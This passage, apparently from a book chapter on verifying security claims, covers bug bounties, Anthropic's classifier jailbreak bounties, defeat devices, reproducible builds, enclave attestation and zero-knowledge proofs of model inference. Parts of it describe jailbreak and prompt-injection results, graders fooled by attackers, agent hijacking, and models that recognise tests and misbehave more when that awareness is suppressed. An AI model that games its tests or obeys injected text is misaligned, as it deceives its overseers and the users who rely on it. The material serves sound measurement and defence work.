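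Vendors can also inflate n, the number of tests, by counting a thousand small variations of the same trick on a model as a thousand independent tests. Counting the people who tried is safer, although they may copy one another.

### Penetration tests, contests and bounties

Vendors invite attacks in several ways. In a penetration test, the vendor or a customer hires a team to try to break in. A cracking contest offers the public a prize until a deadline, while a standing bounty pays for flaws as long as the offer is open.

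| | Penetration test | Cracking contest | Standing bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tries | A hired team, for days or weeks | Anyone who hears of it in time | Anyone, or researchers the vendor has approved |
| What they are told | Whatever the client agrees to share, sometimes source code | Often very little | Usually what any customer knows |
| What they earn | A fee, even if they find nothing | A prize for the first winner | A payment for each flaw the vendor accepts |
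| What counts as a win | Any flaw within the agreed scope | One result that the vendor has defined in advance | Any new flaw that meets the published rules |

These arrangements are typical, and vendors combine them. Swiss Post's intrusion test had a deadline, like a contest, but paid for each finding, like a bounty. Penetration testers have the most dependable pay, but the client chooses them, sets the scope and decides who sees the report, much as vendors do with certification laboratories.

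In December 1998, Schneier argued against cracking contests, saying that most gave entrants less information than a real enemy would have. Jaws Technologies, for example, published an encrypted file and offered a prize for its contents without explaining the algorithm. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize for decrypting a file. Nobody won it, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by several methods.

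Nobody controls the quality of the work in a contest. If ten people spend 100 hours each, they may have done 1,000 hours of distinct analysis or repeated the same 100 hours ten times, and perhaps none of them was competent. Schneier also thought that prizes attracted few experts. At $125 an hour, which he called a conservative rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work and $100,000 for twenty. He considered even the larger sum too small for a thorough analysis, and an entrant might find nothing or lose to somebody faster. Experts could instead take consulting work, which guarantees payment, or publish papers, which build their reputations.

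A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that some successful entrants would keep quiet because they could earn far more by waiting until the product was on sale and then exploiting the flaw they had found.

Schneier made exceptions for a few contests. RSA Security's prizes for factoring large numbers worked because mathematicians already wanted to factor them. His own team offered $10,000 for the best attack on Twofish, its candidate for the AES. Entrants had the full specification, and the rules did not specify what counted as a win, so a partial attack could earn the prize. A buyer learns more from such a contest than from a prize for a complete break, because the results show how far the best attackers got.

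### Reading an unclaimed reward

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposes using rewards to measure a product's cost to break, which he defines as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. The vendor offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability, repairs each one reported, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so the vendor can claim that the product costs at least that much to break. If a $50,000 reward goes unclaimed, a thief who hopes to steal $10,000 from each victim would need to use the same attack on at least five victims to recover his costs.

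A firm could also offer rewards for attacks on a competitor's product. If it pays $5,000 for an attack that works, it has shown that the product can be broken for $5,000 or less. For its own product, the firm could avoid overpaying for flaws by starting with a small reward and raising it gradually. A researcher who found a flaw early could not safely wait for a larger reward, because somebody else might report the flaw first.

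The upper bound is more reliable than the lower bound. When a firm pays a reward, it knows that somebody broke the product and handed over the attack for that sum, though that person might have refused to sell it to a criminal. But a reward can go unclaimed for reasons unrelated to the product's strength.

A reward may go unclaimed because another buyer pays more. Schechter considered researchers who might sell the same flaw to several buyers at a lower price, and argued that one of those buyers would then resell it to the vendor. That argument doesn't apply when another buyer offers more than the vendor. In August 2016 Apple announced rewards of up to $200,000 for flaws in its products. The next month Zerodium, a broker that sold attacks to governments, offered up to $1.5 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Nobody could then infer from an unclaimed $200,000 reward that such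 an attack cost more than $200,000 to find. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that some governments stockpile vulnerabilities, as criminals do.

Vendors cannot solve this simply by bidding higher. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other firms, studied the market with researchers from MIT and Harvard and described the results in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*. They found that price was only one of many influences on whether flaws reached attackers or defenders, and that paying for better tools to find flaws was a more efficient way to use up attackers' stockpiles.

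A reward may also go unclaimed because capable people never looked. A researcher who sees an even chance of losing a $20,000 reward to somebody faster should spend no more than $10,000 worth of time on it. The unclaimed reward therefore supports a lower bound of only $10,000 on the cost of breaking the product. Other researchers may not try because they distrust the judges or refuse to keep their findings secret. A vendor that wants buyers to take an unclaimed reward seriously should publish how many qualified people tried, and for how long.

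### Bounties for AI safeguards

Anthropic has published many of these details for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that protect its Claude models. The filters are language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers for material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution.

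*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large bounty. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and they could usually resubmit a report after learning which answers had been good enough. To win the full prize, a participant needed a method that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would.

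The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial results. That comes to about $20 an hour, a sixth of the rate Schneier called conservative in 1998. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. They also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it looked harmless or by drawing out very long answers that scored points through length.

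The filters in this trial refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold the system in that form. Any vendor can make a model hard to jailbreak by having it refuse nearly everything. A buyer should therefore ask for the refusal rate on ordinary traffic along with the bounty result.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 for the first complete set of answers and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, so if Anthropic had closed the challenge then, it could have announced that nobody had beaten the system. Four participants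 succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in all.

If n is the number of people, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on each person's chance of success, since none of the 183 participants succeeded. At that rate, a group of 339 similar people would have a 99.6 per cent chance of including at least one winner. The two trials had different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the failures in the first were no reason to expect failure in the second. Anthropic points out that the public challenge was easier than a real attack in one way, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out.

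*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares later trials of four versions of the filters. The paper counts a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
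| One filter that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version refused only 0.05 per cent of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic, so blanket refusals do not explain its record. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the figures only weakly support that ranking. If it had been no better than the oldest version, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

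The third version shows how the rule of three can mislead. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rule would put the success rate below one in 190,000. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks in the same version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic also runs continuing programmes alongside such trials. In May 2025 it moved participants to an invitation-only bounty for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found circulating online. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

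Such disputes are hard to settle because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic acknowledged that summer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and the draft includes a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

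In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It made similar offers for GPT-5 and, in April 2026, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI selects the participants and requires them to keep their findings confidential, so buyers learn only what the company chooses to publish. Its public safety bounty, opened in March 2026, covers problems such as hijacked AI agents but excludes general jailbreaks. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, excludes them too.

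### Who may lawfully try

Researchers may also leave a reward unclaimed because they fear a lawsuit or want to publish. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and electronics companies, offered up to $10,000 for removing the hidden marks it planned to use against music piracy. Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues said they had defeated all four marking methods. They gave up the prize because anyone who accepted it had to keep the method secret. Before they could present a paper in April 2001, the music industry warned them they could face action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew the paper, went to court for the right to publish, and presented it that August.

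The DMCA, a 1998 American law, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including the software in products people own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and has granted one for good-faith security research since 2015. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed that exemption but refused a new one for people who test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office had concluded that these researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from the DMCA. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

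Licences can also restrict testing. Oracle began forbidding customers from publishing performance tests after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering measurements of its database in the early 1980s. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews without its consent. A New York court ordered it to stop in 2003.

Flavio Garcia, who helped break the MIFARE Classic, has been on the winning side of one court case and the losing side of another. In July 2008 a Dutch court rejected NXP's lawsuit over the card, holding that any harm to the company would come from selling a defective chip, not from the article about it. In June 2013 Volkswagen won a temporary order from the High Court in London barring Garcia and two colleagues from publishing the secret algorithm of Megamos Crypto, a chip used in its cars to help stop thieves from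 starting them without the key.

The researchers had told the chip's maker about the weakness nine months before they planned to publish. But they had extracted the algorithm from a key-programming tool sold online, and the judge thought the tool's makers had probably obtained it improperly. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Car owners could not read the analysis for two years, though a thief with the same tool might have been able to repeat it.

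Most people who test an AI model do so through an account with its provider, which makes them subject to the provider's terms of use. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures, and other providers have similar rules. A researcher who attempts a jailbreak without an invitation can lose the account they need for their work. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but it is unclear whether this policy covers someone who makes a model produce biased or dangerous text. The policy also does not prevent a company from suing.

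In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They wanted people outside the company to help decide who qualified, so that the company could not protect only researchers friendly to it. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise of this kind, which companies can choose to adopt. The promise does not bind prosecutors. If a model's maker has not adopted it, researchers need the maker's permission or risk having their accounts suspended.

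## Checking that the product tested is the product sold

A test result applies only to the item tested, whether the tester is a laboratory, a code reviewer or a researcher invited by an AI company to attack its model. The researcher, for example, learns only about the version that answers that day. The maker may submit a better version than the one it sells, or change the product after the test. The product may also detect tests and behave better during them. In these cases the tester believes he has seen what customers get, whereas a certificate with a narrow scope at least states what the laboratory examined.

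### Volkswagen's defeat device

Every car model sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission limits. The official test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. From the 2009 to the 2015 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected this test, partly by monitoring the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers has no reason to turn. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned on the full emission controls only during the test, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

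Routine checks missed the cheating for years. Manufacturers did most of the follow-up testing of cars already in use, and the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Testing more cars there would not have helped, because each car would have detected the test.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving. Its engineers put portable equipment in three cars and drove them around California. Two of them, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat, emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the standard allowed, although both passed when tested on rollers. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the excess appeared both in older Volkswagens and in newer ones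 with a different method of cleaning exhaust, so a fault in one component was an unlikely explanation.

The group published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after regulators threatened to withhold certificates for its 2016 diesels. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the university's analysis raised the questions that led to the discovery. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, according to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university.

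The West Virginia engineers drove the cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test, so they did not need to see the source code. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. This makes it harder to write software that detects every test.

### Inspecting Huawei's source code

Unlike a car with a defeat device, which pollutes every day, a backdoor in a telephone network may do nothing until someone uses it. The British government therefore wanted experts to read the source code of Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the country's telecoms equipment. From 2010 they did so at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). The staff had British security clearance, and the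 head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired the centre's oversight board.

The inspectors could read the source code that programmers wrote, but telecoms equipment runs a binary, the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from it. To know that their review applied to the equipment, the inspectors had to compile the source themselves and get the same binary that phone companies had installed. They could not do this reliably, because Huawei's process for building its software was too complex and inconsistent to repeat. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* adds that the same hardware could run different builds in different parts of one network. Huawei could have shown the inspectors clean code and shipped something else, though nobody has shown that it did. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*,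 the NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have repeatable builds, so that the centre could routinely compare the binaries.

In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In the software for one mobile base station, the inspectors had found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, some long out of date. This disorder suggests that Huawei had not prepared a special copy of its code for the inspectors, since it would presumably have tidied it first. But the disorder would also make it hard for an inspector to tell a planted weakness from an ordinary mistake.

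Huawei promised to transform its engineering. Converge Digest reported that in 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board had still seen nothing to give it confidence that the company would succeed. The board's next report (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021) recorded progress in matching binaries to source code but no overall improvement in quality during 2020. By then the government had ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips. It did not claim that the inspectors had found a backdoor.

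### Reproducible builds

In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, an American software company, installed a program that contained a backdoor and carried the company's genuine signature. Spies had broken into the company's build system and added the backdoor during compilation, so customers could not have found it by reading the source code.

Outsiders can detect whether the software sold differs from the software tested if the developer makes its builds reproducible. They compare the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely if even one bit of a file is different.

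1. The developer publishes the exact source code and a list of the compilers and libraries that it used.
2. The developer removes everything that makes two builds of the same source differ, such as the time of compilation or the names of folders.
3. Several independent parties compile the source on their own machines.
4. Each of them publishes the hash of the resulting binary.
5. The customer computes the hash of the program he received and compares it with theirs.

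If the hashes match, the program came from the published source, unless the independent parties colluded or all used the same compromised tool. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. The programmer David Wheeler later developed a check that involves rebuilding the suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one.

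Matching hashes do not show that the source is harmless. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux computers. A volunteer who had spent years gaining the project's trust had hidden it in the official release's test files. Independent parties who compiled that release in the same way would have got identical hashes and the same backdoor.

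### Remote attestation

A customer of an online service cannot hash the program, because it runs on the provider's machine. With attestation, a chip in that machine hashes the program instead. Many modern processors can create an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, which is an area of memory that the rest of the computer should be unable to read or change.

As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and program it loads, producing a hash called a measurement. The customer sends a random number so that nobody can replay an old response. The chip signs this number and the measurement with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. The customer checks the signature with the chip manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the hash of a program he trusts. The signed statement usually also contains an encryption key created inside the enclave,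 so the customer can be sure his messages go to the enclave and not to another computer.

Someone still has to read the program's source and reproduce the build, or the customer will know only that the server runs a program with a certain hash. The customer also has to trust that the chip's manufacturer won't sign a false measurement and that the chip can resist attack. In December 2024 researchers faked attestations from AMD servers with about $10 of equipment, in an attack called BadRAM. AMD issued a firmware update in response. In October 2025 another team extracted attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost under $1,000 to build.

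Both attacks required physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD said the second fell outside their threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or a cloud company's software, but less so for one who suspects an AI provider that keeps the machines in its own building.

### When the AI model tested is not the model served

An AI service consists of a model's weights, the provider's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the filters around it, and settings such as how randomly it chooses words. Changing any of these can change a test result.

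In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. When the downloadable version was later added to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd. A study of the leaderboard that month found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the highest score about two standard errors above their true score.

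Providers also change models that customers already use. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but customers have to trust that they keep this promise. A model's answers can also get worse by accident while its weights stay the same. Anthropic said that infrastructure faults had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16 per cent of requests for one model went to wrongly configured servers.

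Testers sometimes deliberately examine a version that customers will not get. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. Such tests show what the model could do for someone who got past the filters or stole the weights, but not how hard the filters are to defeat. Tests with the filters on may reveal little about what the model can do without them. A test report should therefore state which safeguards were active.

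Models can also recognise tests, even if nobody designed them to. Test questions are often tidier and more contrived than real requests, and training data contains many examples of tests. Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

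A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but seldom consider the possibility unprompted. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations in one automated safety test. This figure excludes suspicions the model did not state. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described the ability to tell tests from real use as increasingly common.

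The closest equivalent to a road test is to give the model real conversations, or imitations it cannot distinguish from them, and to monitor its behaviour in use. Comparing hashes would not expose a model that behaves well only in tests, because its weights are the same in tests and in use, just as a Volkswagen had the same software on the rollers as on the road.

### Detecting a substituted model from its replies

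A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why customers would struggle to notice. The provider can run a compressed copy of the right model or substitute another model for a random share of requests. It can also recognise an auditor's questions and answer only those with the advertised model.

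Honest providers differ too, because they choose their own settings and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) separates these differences from fraud by using the auditor's own copy of the advertised model. The auditor calculates how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it, and compares this with the average for the model's own writing. A provider's settings shift all the replies together, while a substitute model adds a few that stand out. The auditor therefore adjusts for the shared shift and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations above the average.

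The method was tested on providers that substituted another model for 10 per cent of replies, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. It caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged each honest provider in the main trial at most 6.9 per cent of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method never detected it at 10 per cent of replies and caught it only 7 per cent of the time when it wrote a quarter of them.

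The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use this method on closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking such services using the reasoning summaries they show users. Statistical methods like these can justify suspicion of a provider, but a customer cannot use them to determine which model wrote a particular reply.

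### Running the test inside an enclave

Attestation can link each reply to a particular model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proving which version is running appears feasible with current methods. Such proof would show a customer whether the server is running the model that outsiders evaluated or a modified one to which their results no longer apply.

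*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that also covers the evaluation. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions in advance, so both check the enclave's attestation and then send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed statement containing hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. This statement goes into a public log. The provider later serves the model from another enclave, which checks the weights against the log and does not run if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its score.

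The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. It produced fewer than two tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from the lack of a graphics processor.

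Newer graphics processors can take part in enclaves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on an older chip shrank as the machine handled more requests together. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already runs an AI service in enclaves and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved.

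Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text they could handle. An enclave can attest that it made the compressed version from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If the provider served the original, customers would again be getting a different product from the one tested.

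Everyone who relies on the score also has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which manufacturer to trust. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as a model's weights or requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to test scores. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them. It then runs the test and proves that those weights produced the answers. A customer can later request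 a proof for a reply they received, to check that the service still uses the same weights. South and colleagues demonstrated this on models up to small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

The checker does not have to repeat the model's work, most of which is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying an *a* × *n* matrix *A* by an *n* × *b* matrix *B* in the usual way takes *abn* multiplications. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) turns both sides of the equation *AB* = *C* into polynomials, where *C* is the claimed answer, and compares them at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a wrong answer almost certainly fails. The number of conditions to prove then grows with *an* + *nb* instead of *abn*, which is about 2,000 times smaller for square matrices with 4,096 rows.

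Producing the proof still takes the developer far longer than running the model. The table gives reported times for several systems, which used different hardware.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch (2025) | GPT-2 | 117 million | 599 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
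| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *ZKTorch* (2025), which reports that an earlier system needed 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM and offers a much faster alternative, which takes milliseconds but requires the developer to reveal some of the weights. The VerInf figure is Anthropic's, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

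FlashProve, which Anthropic released with university and industry collaborators in November 2026, handled the largest model in the table, Maverick. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally. Anyone with an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. At these speeds, a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions, each at FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one graphics processor and 4.7 hours to check. Because of that limit, FlashProve cannot yet cover tests in which a model works with tools for hours.

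*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times the resources of ordinary running, though the baseline is Solberg's own software. Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words, while FlashProve checks one token by default. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

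Both systems prove the calculations of a modified model, not the original. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the machine handles together. A proof needs one exact answer, so Sable and FlashProve use versions of the model that calculate in whole numbers. Sable's version and the original rank the same next token first 86.3 per cent of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another, according to Solberg. If these differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top-ranked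 token at every position. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers too. Song (2026) aims instead, in *FlashProve-Next*, to prove replies from unmodified commercial software, but has not finished proving that the fastest version of his method keeps the weights secret.

The customer also has to know which model a commitment stands for. As Ticong points out, the customer should get the fingerprint from someone they trust, such as the auditor who tested the model, and not only from the provider they are checking.

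Neither an enclave nor a proof can show that the test was a good one. Meta could have published a valid proof for the best of its 27 variants, and nobody would have known about the other 26 unless the rules required a record of every run. One test that Schnabl and colleagues ran in their enclave was ToxicChat, a collection of conversations in which only 1.78 per cent of the prompts are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in a sample of 500. Even if the model had resisted all nine, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack success rate per attempt would have been about 28 per cent.

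## How robustness claims for AI models are tested

Buyers usually see a safety score as a percentage and seldom see how many attacks it is based on. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model had resisted 99.99 per cent of direct prompt injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A prompt injection is text that gets a model to obey an attacker instead of the people it is working for. In the indirect kind, the attacker hides the text in an email, web page or file that the model will read. The failure rates were 0.01 per cent for direct injections and 2.87 per cent for indirect ones, so indirect injections succeeded nearly 300 times as often, even though the two scores look close.

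### What "blocks 99% of attacks" leaves out

A vendor can choose easy attacks to test its model against. Old jailbreaks circulate for years and developers train new models to refuse them, so a recent model will usually score well against them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score too close to the top of the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI trained another model to search for new attacks.

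The number of attempts matters as much. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every test case had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have reached 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The actual rate grew more slowly, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some cases and almost never in others. A buyer therefore cannot work out persistent attackers' success rate from the figure for one attempt.

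Vendors also define a successful attack differently. In some tests an attack succeeds if the model prints a set phrase, and in others only if the model does something harmful, such as emailing private data to a stranger. Software usually grades the results, and attackers can fool it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an automated attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, so those scores did not measure the strength of the defence. They checked their successful attacks by hand.

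The percentage also omits the harmless requests that a filter blocks. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are attacks, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless requests. It will block 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99 per cent of what it blocks is harmless. Developers sometimes improve one measure while worsening the other. In some coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

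### One competition, two success rates

Nasr and 13 co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to hijack AI agents, models that can use tools such as email and calendars. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a standard set of office and travel chores with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Each challenge combined one task, one model and, in many cases, one defence.

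The researchers published the share of submissions that succeeded in each of 30 defended set-ups. The share was below 5 per cent in 18 of them, and the median was just under 3 per cent, but participants eventually beat every challenge. The same data could therefore support a vendor's claim that the defences typically blocked 97 per cent of attacks and a critic's claim that attackers beat 100 per cent of the challenges.

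Both figures are attack success rates. The vendor's is the share of attempts that succeeded, and it depends heavily on who took part. Many clumsy attempts by beginners will lower it without making the product any stronger. Differences between participants can even make a defence appear to help attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence called Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent succeeded with it, probably because the people who attacked the defended version were more skilled or had more practice.

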